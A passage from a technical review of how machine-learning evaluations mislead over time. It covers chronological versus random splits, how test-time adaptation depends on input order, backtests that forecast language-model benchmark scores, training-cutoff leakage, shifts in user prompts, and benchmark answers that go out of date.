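Suppose a model scores 92% on a random split, 86% on isolated blocks and 81% on the later period. The six-point drop between the first two scores measures leakage, and the five-point drop between the last two measures shift. This division is approximate, because the isolated blocks still have training data before and after them.

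The gap should be longer when the resemblance lasts longer. At f = 0.95, the correlation between two days takes about two months to fall below 0.05. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for finding leakage in biomedical models, also recommends separation beyond chronological order in some settings.

But leaving a gap between the training and test periods makes the training data older. Cai and Ye found that, with the validation and test sets held fixed, training on data right up to the validation or test period improved results by an average of 1.62% compared with stopping earlier. If a team will retrain every night, it can train on yesterday's cases, and a two-month gap would make the forecast too pessimistic. When the goal is to predict deployed performance, the gap should match the real delay between the newest labelled case and the model's use, and longer gaps should be kept for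 diagnosis.

*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) comes close to this design in a study of how long lines of code survive before someone removes them. The researchers kept the model and the lines fixed and changed only the split. They measured concordance, the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order. It was 0.83 when they split the lines by file, about 0.75 when they split by commit (a batch of changes saved together), and 0.72 when they tested forward in time within the same half-year. Lines from one commit tend to survive or be removed together, and splitting by file puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. Keeping them together removed about 0.08 of the 0.11 inflation, so most of the inflation came from this leakage.

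*TOKAMARK* (Rousseau, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,573 plasma discharges, each lasting a few seconds, from a British fusion reactor. Its random and chronological splits both keep every discharge whole, so overlapping stretches of one discharge can't appear in both the training and test data. The chronological split tests on the last two experimental campaigns. In one task, forecasting X-ray signals, a neural network's error rose from 0.28 under the random split to 1.10 under the chronological one. The error of a simple rule that repeats the last known value fell from 0.32 to 0.16.

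The later signals were therefore easier to predict by repetition, so harder cases can't be the whole explanation. Rousseau and colleagues suggest that recalibrated sensors may have changed the data between campaigns. Under the random split, the better of their two networks beat the simple rule on all six tasks they tried. Under the chronological split, the rule beat that network on three of the six. A developer who relied on the random split would have picked the worse method for those three tasks.

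### One future or several

A single chronological cut can also mislead, because it tests only one future period. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) reports tests of three models that predict clicks on advertisements. At one cut date, the random split's AUC was higher than the next day's by 0.0135 to 0.0141, but at another the difference was between −0.0009 and 0.0008. A team that tried only the second date would have concluded that random splits don't inflate scores.

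*AndroTruth* (2025) gives a more extreme example. It tests how well models sort malicious apps into families, splitting the data by date at 2020, 2021 and 2022. One model's accuracy was about 3% at each of the first two splits and 75.6% at the last. Its macro F1, which weights every family equally, was about 20% or lower at all three, so the high accuracy probably reflects a few common families in the last test set.

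Cross-validation uses every period, so its average is steadier, but its usual error bar is too narrow. Roth tested nominal 95% intervals from five-fold cross-validation on about 1,800 ordinary datasets, holding out half of each dataset for a separate estimate. The intervals contained that estimate only 55% of the time. The formula divides the standard deviation of the five results by √5, which treats them as independent, although the models behind them share most of their training data. Without that division, coverage rose to about 87%. Correlated drift would add uncertainty that neither version includes.

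Roth treats the walk-forward score as correct, as Pendlebury and colleagues do with their chronological score. To find out which method better predicts later error, a researcher would have to compute both scores from data up to some date and compare them with the error after that date. Cai and Ye use a later period, but they report how well the chosen models performed there, not how closely the validation scores matched that performance.

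In the theory section's example, a monthly average has a standard deviation of 2.4 points around long-run accuracy, and a yearly average 0.95 points. Suppose a random split covers a whole year and leakage inflates its score by b points. Ignoring sampling noise, its typical error is √(b² + 0.95²), compared with 2.4 for a single month's forward test. The random split is therefore closer to long-run accuracy if b is below about 2.2 points. Twelve monthly forward tests estimate long-run accuracy better than either, because they average over the year and avoid this leakage. However, they require twelve rounds of training, and the early models may look worse than the deployed one because they had less data.

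When two models are compared on a random split, any inflation they share cancels out. If the models' scores over time correlate at 0.9, a single month's forward test measures the difference between them with an error of about 1.1 points, and a year of tests reduces that error to about 0.4 points. The random split is then worse than the single month's test only if leakage favours one model by more than about a point, as it might with a model like TabR.

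If accuracy falls by half a point a month, the latest forward test predicts next month's expected accuracy better than the average of the last twelve. That average is 3.25 points too high, while the latest test is only half a point too high on average. The latest test is noisier, but its typical error is still smaller, at 2.5 points against 3.4. A random split over the same year would be just as out of date as the twelve-test average, and leakage would inflate its score further.

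## Stream experiments: how the order of test inputs changes the result

For a frozen model that handles each case separately, reordering the test inputs changes the performance path and the spread of the monthly means, but not the overall average. With an adaptive model, the result on each case also depends on earlier cases:

- frozen: (1/n) Σ m(f(x_i), y_i)
- adaptive: (1/n) Σ m(f_i(x_i), y_i), where f_i is the model after its updates on earlier inputs

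Shuffling the inputs changes every f_i, so it can also change the average. A shuffled offline test can therefore give the wrong average performance for an adaptive model, even if it contains exactly the inputs the model will receive in use.

### How a model adapts during use

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on the inputs it receives in use, without the right answers. Wild-Time's stream protocol, by contrast, provides labels for each update. Most experiments use image classifiers and process a batch of perhaps 64 images at a time. A common version works like this:

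1. The network computes features of each image and normalises each feature by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. A frozen network uses the values from its training data, while an adaptive one re-estimates them from the current batch.
2. The network gives each image a probability p_c for every class c.
3. The method computes the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p_c log p_c. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.
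4. It adjusts a few parameters to lower the batch's average entropy, which makes the predictions more confident.
5. The next batch starts from the adjusted parameters.

If fog changes a feature by the same amount in every image, re-estimating the mean removes the change. This works well only if the batch has roughly the usual mix of classes.

In an invented example, a classifier tells cars from cats by a single feature, which is 7 to 9 for cars and 1 to 3 for cats. The training mean is 5, and the classifier calls anything above the mean a car. A faulty camera then adds 5 to every value. The same twenty images, half of them cars, arrive in two batches of ten.

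| Order of the images | Frozen model | Adaptive model |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars and five cats in each batch | 10 of 20 right | 20 of 20 right |
| Nine cars and a cat, then nine cats and a car | 10 of 20 right | 12 of 20 right |

The frozen model labels every image a car in either order. In the batch of nine cars and one cat, four cars have a value of 12, one has 13 and four have 14, while the cat has 7. The batch mean is 12.4, so the adaptive model labels the four cars with a value of 12 as cats. It makes four errors in the same way in the batch of nine cats. With a working camera, the frozen model would label all twenty images correctly, but the adaptive model would still get only twelve right in the second order.

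Entropy minimisation can make the damage last. Given a batch of cars, the model can lower the entropy of its predictions by favouring "car" for every input, and it carries this bias into the next batch. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes the end state as model collapse, in which the model assigns all inputs to a few classes.

### The same images in two orders

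*NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) tested six existing methods on inputs in shuffled and correlated order. The inputs were photos from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which have 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, with 15 artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog applied at the highest severity. The names of the corrupted datasets end in "-C".

The researchers made the correlated CIFAR streams by dividing each stream into consecutive slots and spreading each class's images over the slots in proportions drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution. The distribution's parameter δ controls how even the proportions are. They set δ to 0.1, which puts most of a class's images in a few slots. For ImageNet, they sorted the images by class.

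Of the six methods, BN Stats only re-estimates the normalisation values, and ONDA keeps a running average of them. PL trains the model on its own predicted labels, and TENT minimises prediction entropy. CoTTA averages predictions to make them steadier and occasionally restores some original parameters. LAME adjusts the output probabilities without changing the parameters. The table gives error rates in percent, with Gong and colleagues' own method, also called NOTE, in the last row.

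| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, correlated | Average of three datasets, shuffled | Average of three datasets, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 42.3 | 42.3 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| BN Stats | 21.6 | 73.4 | 48.1 | 78.5 |
| ONDA | 21.7 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 67.4 |
| PL | 21.6 | 75.4 | 46.4 | 80.2 |
| TENT | 18.8 | 76.4 | 45.0 | 80.1 |
| CoTTA | 17.8 | 75.5 | 44.6 | 78.9 |
| LAME | 44.1 | 36.2 | 66.4 | 60.7 |
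| NOTE | 20.1 | 21.1 | 45.6 | 49.6 |

On CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA more than halves the frozen model's error when the test images are shuffled, but nearly doubles it when they arrive in correlated order. The ranking of the six earlier methods also nearly reverses between the two orders, with a rank correlation of −0.93. LAME moves from last in shuffled order to first in correlated order.

Correlated order did less harm on CIFAR-100-C, where ONDA had an error of 49.6% and the frozen model had 66.6%. With a hundred classes, a slot probably still contains a reasonable mix. Larger batches also reduced the harm for most methods because they contain more classes, but they make users wait longer for predictions.

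### How the NOTE method works

Gong and colleagues changed both the normalisation and the choice of images for updates. Their network normalises each image separately, starting from the training values. It adjusts a value only if the image's own statistic differs by more than four standard errors, and then only by the excess. A batch full of cars therefore can't distort how any one car image is normalised.

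For its updates, the method keeps a memory of 64 images, balanced by predicted class. If a new image's class isn't the most common in memory, it replaces a random image from the most common class. Otherwise, it replaces an image of its own class with a probability equal to the number of that class in memory divided by the number seen so far. For example, if cars are the most common class, with 10 in memory and 200 seen, a new car has a 5% chance of entering. This keeps the memory from filling up with the latest cars, but it depends on predicted classes, which may be wrong.

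Much of the improvement came from the new normalisation alone. Without any updates, it cut the error on CIFAR-10-C from 42.3% to 24.6%. The error was the same in both orders, as expected for a model that handles each image separately. The full method reduced error by a further 3.5 points in correlated order and 4.5 in shuffled order. On ImageNet-C, the full method's error was 70.3% in shuffled order and 80.6% in sorted order, so the memory didn't remove the effect of order there.

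### Larger buffers

*Diversity-Aware Buffer for Coping with Temporally Correlated Data Streams* (Döbler, Marencke and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a larger memory, or buffer, closes the gap. Its method, DAB, stores only images whose predictions differ enough from recent predictions, and waits to update until enough images from different classes have entered the buffer. The table gives error rates on drawings, paintings and other unusual versions of ImageNet classes, with the same images in both orders.

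| Method, buffer size and order | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-D109 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, either order | 56.0 | 70.6 | 53.6 |
| DAB, 64 images, shuffled | 47.8 | 60.9 | 47.1 |
| DAB, 64 images, sorted by class | 56.0 | 74.4 | 57.0 |
| DAB, 4,096 images, sorted by class | 50.6 | 63.7 | 49.1 |
| NOTE, 64 images, shuffled | 51.8 | 63.5 | 49.5 |
| NOTE, 64 images, sorted by class | 53.4 | 66.7 | 54.1 |
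| NOTE, 4,096 images, sorted by class | 52.6 | 64.2 | 50.7 |

With 4,096 stored images, both methods came within three points of their shuffled results. That many uncompressed images take up about 600 megabytes at a typical size of 224 by 224 pixels, which may be too much for a small device. On ImageNet-C, NOTE's error with the large buffer was 62.9%, still above the frozen model's 60.2%. DAB's was 49.6%, close to its 47.4% in shuffled order. These two DAB figures aren't directly comparable, because the sorted test used ten times as many images.

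These experiments used a vision transformer, which doesn't need batch statistics for normalisation. TENT's error on ImageNet-R was almost the same in either order, and on ImageNet-Sketch it was lower in sorted order (66.7%) than in shuffled order (70.5%). On ImageNet-C, however, it rose from 54.5% in shuffled order to 80.6% in sorted order. Removing batch statistics therefore helps in some cases but doesn't make entropy minimisation safe.

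### Batches that imitate video

Sorting by class puts different cars next to each other, whereas a video shows the same car repeatedly. Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues (2025) first imitated this repetition in *ADVMEM* by duplicating images within each batch of CIFAR-10-C. The frozen model's error was 44.1%. Duplicates raised the error of RoTTA, a method with a balanced memory, from 27.6% on an ordinary correlated stream to 66.8%, and CoTTA's from 75.5% to 89.1%.

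The researchers then built a dataset of more than 220,000 images, covering about 23,000 objects in 21 classes. The images come from tracklets, which are sequences of crops that follow one object through a video. The researchers added artificial corruptions and tested three kinds of stream. In the third, objects of the same class arrive in bursts.

| Method | One frame per object, shuffled | Whole tracklets in random order | Whole tracklets, classes in bursts |
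|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 62.4 | not reported | not reported |
| TENT | 46.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| SHOT-IM | 39.3 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| RoTTA | 53.4 | 51.3 | 79.3 |
| SHOT-IM with prefilled memory | not reported | 48.9 | 91.7 |
| RoTTA with prefilled memory | not reported | 51.9 | 75.5 |

TENT and SHOT-IM became almost useless on whole tracklets, given that random guessing among 21 classes would be wrong 95.2% of the time. SHOT-IM had been the best method on shuffled frames, but its objective rewards confident predictions that are spread across many classes, which is the wrong goal when a batch shows one object.

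The frozen model's 62.4% is only an approximate reference for the other two streams, because they include several frames of each object. Even so, RoTTA probably did better than the frozen model when tracklets came in random order and worse when classes came in bursts.

Alhuwaider and colleagues address this problem by filling the memory with synthetic images before deployment. They make each image by altering random noise until the model assigns it to a chosen class. Compared with starting from an empty memory, this nearly halved SHOT-IM's error on tracklets in random order, but it helped much less when classes came in bursts.

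It is unclear how strongly the images in these streams are correlated. Alhuwaider and colleagues describe a batch of 64 as exactly one tracklet, but the dataset's totals imply about ten images per object. A batch of 64 frames of one object would be an extreme case of correlation. They kept every fifth frame, so the batch would cover about eleven seconds if the video ran at 30 frames a second.

### Long and recurring streams

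*On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes changes in the environment, such as the weather, from similarity between neighbouring inputs. The streams so far mainly vary the similarity. To vary the environment, researchers usually present one corruption after another, each for a fixed number of images, according to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026). Newer protocols use gradual changes, irregular durations and recurring conditions.

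Lim and colleagues tested methods on a long stream in which each corruption gradually fades into the next, at three levels of difficulty. The table shows their accuracies converted to error rates. ETA is a version of entropy minimisation that updates the model only on selected images.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 66.1 | 83.1 | 98.7 |
| RoTTA | 97.7 | 98.2 | 99.3 |
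| ETA | 56.8 | 81.0 | 99.7 |
| ETA with full resets at fixed intervals | 50.5 | 60.6 | 90.2 |
| ETA with selective resets | 48.8 | 58.1 | 82.9 |

RoTTA, the most robust method on the tracklet streams, did far worse than the frozen model here. Lim and colleagues tested ten methods without add-ons. Four did worse than the frozen model at the easy level, and six did worse at the hard level.

A full reset restores all the original parameters, which removes accumulated errors but also useful adjustments. Lim and colleagues' selective reset starts when the model's predictions concentrate on a few classes more than their running average does. It restores the layers nearest the output first, and restores more layers when the concentration is further above that average. They chose its settings on a small part of the hard stream, which may have improved its results on that stream. They didn't run the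 same long stream in shuffled order, so the results show that resets can prevent collapse but not that they bring performance back to its level on shuffled inputs.

The benefit of fixed resets also depends on when the changes occur. In one hard stream, fixed resets cut the error of a stronger method, ROID, from 90.4% to 86.0% when the corruptions were of equal length, but raised it from 83.5% to 84.0% when the lengths varied at random. Each full reset also causes a sudden drop in accuracy while the model readapts. These drops make performance in deployment more variable, which an average over shuffled inputs would not show.

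An adaptive model can get better or worse when the same conditions recur. Lim and colleagues repeated four severe corruptions of ImageNet twenty times, and the error of the adaptive method ETA fell from 69.4% on the first pass to 64.2% on the last. On four types of picture from ImageNet-D109, its error rose from 58.8% to 65.8%, close to the frozen model's 67.5%. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) proposes another benchmark with recurring conditions. It describes the intervals between returns as variable, but its published formula makes each group of corruptions return at a fixed interval.

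Adaptation can remain effective over time. In *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bayesian Conditional Priors* (2026), the proposed method beat unadapted CLIP, an image-and-text model, on the second half of every stream tested. The average gain was 8 to 11 points in mean average precision, depending on the network.

### What measured streams add

The size of the harm depends heavily on how researchers construct the correlation. ImageNet has 50 test images per class, so a batch of 64 from a sorted stream contains only two or three classes. On such streams, Gong and colleagues found that CoTTA's error rose from 71.5% to 97.0%. Lim and colleagues used a Dirichlet distribution with δ = 0.1, and CoTTA's error rose only from 64.5% to 64.7%. The networks differed too, but the same δ doesn't make streams equally difficult in every dataset.

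Gong and colleagues also ran tests on three streams in their recorded order. KITTI contains video from a car, to which the researchers added artificial rain. HARTH contains movement data for recognising activities, recorded by sensors on the lower back for training and on the thigh for testing. ExtraSensory contains smartphone data from people's daily lives. The table gives error rates.

| Method | KITTI | HARTH | ExtraSensory |
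|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 12.3 | 62.6 | 50.2 |
| BN Stats | 35.4 | 68.6 | 56.0 |
| ONDA | 26.3 | 69.3 | 48.2 |
| TENT | 39.6 | 64.1 | 56.0 |
| CoTTA | 35.4 | 68.7 | 56.0 |
| LAME | 11.3 | 61.0 | 50.7 |
| NOTE | 10.9 | 51.0 | 45.4 |

Adaptation also increased error on real streams. BN Stats, TENT and CoTTA roughly tripled the frozen model's error on KITTI but added only 1.5 to 6.1 points on the other two datasets. NOTE had the lowest error on all three, but its lead over the frozen model on KITTI was smaller than the variation between training runs.

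These results don't isolate the effect of order, because Gong and colleagues didn't report shuffled versions of the three streams. If most objects on a drive are cars, even shuffled batches will be unbalanced.

Correlation can also help a method that uses it. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) adjusts each prediction using the preceding ones. On the paper's most strongly correlated stream, this cut the base model's error from 23.2% to 20.3%. But on a random stream it raised the error from 23.0% to 23.2%, so a shuffled test would have led a developer to reject the method.

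A team planning to deploy an adaptive model can replay its own recorded inputs in their original order, with the same batch size, buffer and reset schedule it will use in deployment. Running a frozen copy of the model on the same inputs would show when adaptation hurts performance. Starting the replay from several different dates would show how much the result depends on which inputs come first.

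## Backtests: how well a language model's earlier scores predict its later ones

Someone choosing a language model for next year could compare models by their average scores over many years of test cases, or only by their scores on the newest ones. Thomas and colleagues compared these options in a backtest. They sorted dated test cases by year, hid one year's score and tried to predict it from earlier years' scores. Their results concern the level of performance and the ranking of models, but provide less evidence about spread because every forecast is a single number without a range.

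### Design of the main study

The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families. The models have between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. Six also ran in a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, for a total of 19 configurations. None could search the web or use other tools.

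Most of the 12 datasets contain scientific or professional text. In one, the model assigns US patents from 2006–2024 to technical classes. In others, it answers questions about news articles from 2007–2020, decides whether a court opinion from 2006–2019 cites a given case, or rates the severity of software flaws published in 2019–2025. The collection also includes Wild-Time's paper titles.

Each configuration has one score per year on every dataset and one per month on ten of them. Each forecast required at least five earlier years or twelve earlier months of scores with no gaps.

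An "earlier" score here is a score on older test cases, regardless of when the test was run. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, long after the 2012 and 2013 patents. The forecasting method predicted the 2013 score without using it, but the model's training data may have included plenty of text from 2013.

### Four ways to predict the next score

The mean of all past scores corresponds to the usual practice of pooling test cases of every age. At the other extreme, a forecaster can use the latest score alone. Exponential smoothing is a compromise, which keeps a running level and updates it after each new score s_t:

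level_t = α s_t + (1 − α) level_{t−1}.

The setting α is between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, the latest score counts for half of the forecast, the one before it for a quarter, and so on.

Suppose a model scores 60, 62, 61, 66 and 68 in five successive years. The mean is 63.4. With α = 0.5, the smoothed level starts at 60 and moves to 61, 61, 63.5 and 65.75. The table compares the forecasts for year 6 with two possible outcomes.

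| Predictor | Forecast | Error if year 6 is 69 | Error if year 6 is 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all past scores | 63.4 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Exponential smoothing | 65.75 | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| Latest score | 68 | 1 | 4 |

The latest score is a better guide than the long-run mean if the recent rise lasts, but not if it was temporary. For the autoregressive path in the theory section, the expected squared error is 2s²(1 − f) for the latest value and s² for the long-run mean, so the latest value has the lower expected error when f is above 0.5.

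The fourth predictor, Chronos-2, is a neural network pretrained on many other time series. It extends the series of past scores, so it can pick up a trend as well as a level. Han and colleagues' adaptive rolling window addresses the related problem of estimating current performance instead of the next period's.

### Errors in the predicted level

The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points. The last column covers LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of 1,055 programming-contest problems released between May 2023 and April 2025. Scores on it have been published for 28 models.

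| Predictor | 12 datasets, yearly | 10 datasets, monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all past scores | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

Predicting later scores from the latest available score, instead of the historical mean, reduces the error by about a third on yearly data, a fifth on monthly data and 45.1% on LiveCodeBench. The yearly reduction is only 1.1 points, and the historical mean is off by only three points on average. For a team that needs a rough estimate of accuracy on patents or medical abstracts, an old pooled score may be good enough.

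Thomas and colleagues predicted each month's score from a single score 1 to 48 months earlier. As the gap grew, small errors grew a little and large errors grew more. The 90th-percentile error rose by 2.5 points between the shortest and longest gaps. With related versions of the same model merged, the average error on LiveCodeBench rose from 8.2 points with a one-month-old score to 18.7 points with a year-old one.

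Sampling noise probably explains why smoothing past scores predicts better than using the latest score alone for monthly scores but not for yearly ones. Five of the datasets have about 750 to 830 cases a month. If a model has a 70% chance of getting each case right, its scores in two months of 800 cases will differ by about 1.8 points on average by chance. Monthly predictions based on the latest score had an error of 1.74 points. Scores vary less under the scoring rules that give partial credit, but noise must still account for much of that error. A yearly score based on 10,000 cases has far less noise, so averaging over several years mainly adds out-of-date information.

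LiveCodeBench has only about 44 problems a month. For a model that solves half of them, chance could make two monthly scores differ by up to 8.5 points on average, which is as large as the entire error when the latest score is used as the prediction. The lag comparison uses 336 predictions for each age of score, but they cover the same 12 months for all 28 models, so an unusually hard month affects 28 predictions at once. Thomas and colleagues checked the effect of individual months by leaving out one at a time, and the improvement over the historical mean stayed between 41.5% and 49.3%.

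Performance doesn't always get worse on newer cases. The researchers also tested Sol and Luna, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from July 2026. Both models scored lower on newer cases when matching citations to scientific papers, but higher on newer questions about news. In both tasks, the latest year's score was the best single predictor of the next year's. Two Gemma 3 models, given both the image and the title, were also better at spotting fake Reddit posts from later years in a set covering 2012 to 2019. A team that assumed scores would steadily fall would have adjusted its estimates in the wrong direction on the news and Reddit tasks.

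### Choosing between models

In a separate test, Thomas and colleagues used each forecasting method to choose from a shortlist, taking the model with the highest predicted score. They recorded how often this model turned out to be the best and, when it didn't, how many points it fell short. With yearly scores, using the latest score or Chronos-2 identified the best model more often than using the historical mean, and led to about half as many choices that fell more than two points short.

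Old scores failed most severely as predictors on Wild-Time's paper titles. For all 11 target years, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest average score over earlier years, but Qwen3 32B in thinking mode was the best model in 10 of those target years. Qwen had overtaken Llama on newer papers, but the average still came mostly from years before that change.

With monthly scores, Chronos-2 still improved model selection. The latest score had a smaller average error than the historical mean, but choosing by it found the best model less often and led to choices that fell further short of the best.

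A forecast can be accurate but rank models badly. Suppose three models will score 60, 58 and 50. A forecast of 59, 60 and 50 has an average error of only one point, but it ranks the second-best model first. Anyone who chose that model would get a score two points below the best.

To measure this effect, Thomas and colleagues split each model's forecast error into the average error of all 19 configurations for that dataset and period, and the remainder:

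e_m = ē + (e_m − ē).

Only the remainder can affect the ranking. The table shows how much each method reduced average error relative to the historical mean, before and after the researchers removed the shared part.

| Predictor | Reduction in total error | Reduction without shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Latest score, yearly | 35.1% | 25.5% |
| Chronos-2, yearly | 37.1% | 23.0% |
| Latest score, monthly | 19.8% | 3.3% |
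| Chronos-2, monthly | 38.2% | 23.3% |

Most of the latest score's monthly advantage over the historical mean comes from changes that affect all models alike, such as a run of easy cases. The latest score is hardly better at predicting the differences between models, and one month gives a noisier estimate of those differences than a long average does. These results fit the theory section's argument that shared changes don't affect a ranking. However, the table doesn't provide the correlation needed for that section's formula, because it measures how much forecasts improve, not how closely the models' scores move together.

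### Test periods that the models had already read about

Four of the 12 datasets end in 2022 or earlier, before any of the tested models were released, so every "future" score in them comes from a period that the models' training data could cover. If something changes abruptly when training ends, predicting a model's score for the first year afterward is harder than predicting its 2015 score from its 2014 score.

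Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, compared models' scores on LiveCodeBench problems from the 160 days before and after each model's training cutoff, the date of its latest training data. Because later problems might be harder, they measured each score relative to those of models with cutoffs in 2025. By this measure, GPT-4o scored 9.0 points higher on problems from before its October 2023 cutoff than on later ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9.5 points higher on problems from before its April 2024 cutoff. They found no significant jump at the other dates they tested. A developer who used the last score before the cutoff to predict the next one would have overestimated it by about nine points for this reason alone.

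A model doesn't have to remember an answer fully to gain from it. Zhang and Stadie work this out for forecasting questions, where the error is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome, it removes

w(2 − w)

of the honest forecast's error. Suppose a model would honestly give a 60% probability to an event that then happens. Its error is 0.16. A vague memory that raises the forecast to 80% moves it halfway to the truth and cuts the error to 0.04, so half the information removes three quarters of the error.

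Scores can also decline after the cutoff without any memorised answers, because the model's knowledge gets older. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models on questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five still did clearly better on the older half of the questions. They prove that an analyst can't use scores from before and after a cutoff to separate the effect of memorised answers from that of fresher knowledge without outside information, such as results from a comparable model that couldn't have seen the answers. The distinction matters for a forecast because the benefit of memorised answers disappears at the cutoff, while ageing knowledge can keep lowering the score for as long as the model is in use.

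Two checks by Thomas and colleagues weaken this objection. On LiveCodeBench, they repeated the comparison using only target months after each model's cutoff, and predicting from the latest score gave an error 49.4% lower than predicting from the historical mean. When they also restricted the past scores to months after the cutoff, the error was 39.0% lower. The value of recent scores on this benchmark therefore doesn't depend on problems the models may have memorised.

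In the other check, they trained their own small language models, so they knew what was in each one's training data. For every cutoff year, they trained one model on all web text up to that year and another on only the last five years. They then used results from the latest test year to predict which would do better in the following year. The prediction was right in 97% of cases across web text, medical papers and research papers. With five-year-old test data, it was right only 51% of the time on web text, which is about chance, but it stayed about as reliable as before on the two kinds of papers. This is stronger evidence about ranking than the main backtest, because the models had not been trained on text from the target year. It covers only pairs of similar models, though, and the results for papers show that old test data can still be enough to pick the better model.

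### Difficulty, wording and the way data are collected

A score can also change over time because of how researchers wrote or collected the test cases. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing which programs would solve them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worse on original problems released after their training cutoffs, but their scores on the reworded versions showed no clear decline.

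They found a similar contrast with scientific papers. When they hid words in the abstracts of 400 papers and asked three models to fill them in, accuracy was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower for papers published after the cutoff. But when they had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers, eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs. The first result could plausibly be explained by the models' familiarity with the wording of older abstracts. The second remains unexplained, though Zhang and colleagues suggest newer papers may include more trivial results and so produce easier questions.

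Part of a benchmark's trend may therefore come from old problems that the model recognises. Live users mostly ask in their own words, so a team shouldn't expect the same trend in deployment. In Thomas and colleagues' citation task, the possible answers include every paper cited in the source article. If reference lists have grown longer, recent cases have more wrong options, which would lower scores even for a model that knows recent papers as well as older ones. This added difficulty need not affect a user who asks about a single citation.

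The collection method can also produce apparent drift. In three large collections of web text that Thomas and colleagues examined, the sharpest change came in 2017, when the organisation that gathered the pages expanded its coverage to many more sites. Other choices hide drift, including one made in their patent dataset, which labels every patent with its current classification, even old ones. The dataset therefore leaves out changes over time in how the patent office would label the same invention.

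### Changes in what users ask

Patents and court opinions are very different from the requests people type into a chatbot. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) used WildChat, a record of conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. People got free access to the models in exchange for letting researchers keep the data. Seegmiller and Preum took the first prompt and response from each of 479,000 English conversations.

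Their framework, called LENS, tests what happens when a model learns from older prompts than the ones it has to answer:

1. Sort the prompts by date and divide them into 12 groups of equal size. The paper calls these months, although a busy period fills a group faster than a quiet one.
2. Train a model on 10,000 prompts and responses from groups up to some date.
3. Train a second copy of the same base model on 10,000 examples that extend up to the period of the test prompts.
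4. Give both copies 100 new prompts from that period and have GPT-4o judge which answer is better.

The researchers repeated this for 64 combinations of dates and three base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The model with older training data lost 44% of comparisons, won 37% and tied 16% (the published rates add up to 97%). Leaving out ties, the model with newer data won about 54% of the time. Its advantage tended to grow with the age gap between the two models' training data.

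The paper's abstract gives an average loss of 73%, much larger than the 44% for time alone. The average also includes tests in which the two models learned from different groups of users or different places, where the loss rates were 87% and 88%.

The prompts changed much more than the results. On MAUVE, a measure of similarity between two collections of text, prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average, compared with 0.96 for random samples from the whole record. Later prompts also tended to be longer and to contain more detailed formatting instructions, though this is based on only 30 pairs of examples. Fresher training data gave only a modest advantage in this experiment, so a monitoring team that saw such a change in prompts might overestimate the drop in quality.

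LENS measures how much old training prompts hurt a model's performance, while Thomas and colleagues measure the harm from old evaluations. Seegmiller and Preum didn't use an offline score to predict a later one, and a win rate against a model trained on newer prompts doesn't show whether the older model's quality fell. If later prompts were harder for both models, the win rate could stay the same while both gave users worse answers. To test more directly whether an offline score predicts a later one, developers can replay recent live conversations through a new model before its release.

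### Answers that go out of date

Concept drift can also make a test's stored answers wrong. A benchmark from 2023 listed China as the answer to "What is the most populated country in the world?", but the correct answer is now India. A model with current knowledge would answer India and be marked wrong.

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five benchmarks of factual knowledge, released between 2017 and 2023, for outdated answers. They used a language model to find questions whose answers can change, which made up 2% to 20% of each benchmark. In July 2025, they searched the web for current answers and compared them with the benchmarks' stored answers and with answers from eight language models. Human reviewers judged about 90% of a sample of the retrieved answers correct.

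Among questions whose answers can change, the stored answer disagreed with the current one in 37% of cases on TriviaQA, 37% on TruthfulQA and 28% on SelfAware. Some of these disagreements must be retrieval errors. The published rates for BoolQ (64%) and Natural Questions (24%) are inconsistent with the rest of the paper's data. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the current answer on 77.8% of these questions, and on 17.1% it agreed with the current answer but not the stored one. It therefore agreed with both on about 61%, so the stored and current answers can disagree on at most 39%. A similar calculation shows that the rate for Natural Questions should be at least 35%. Both published rates are identical to accuracies the paper reports elsewhere for another model, which suggests a copying error.

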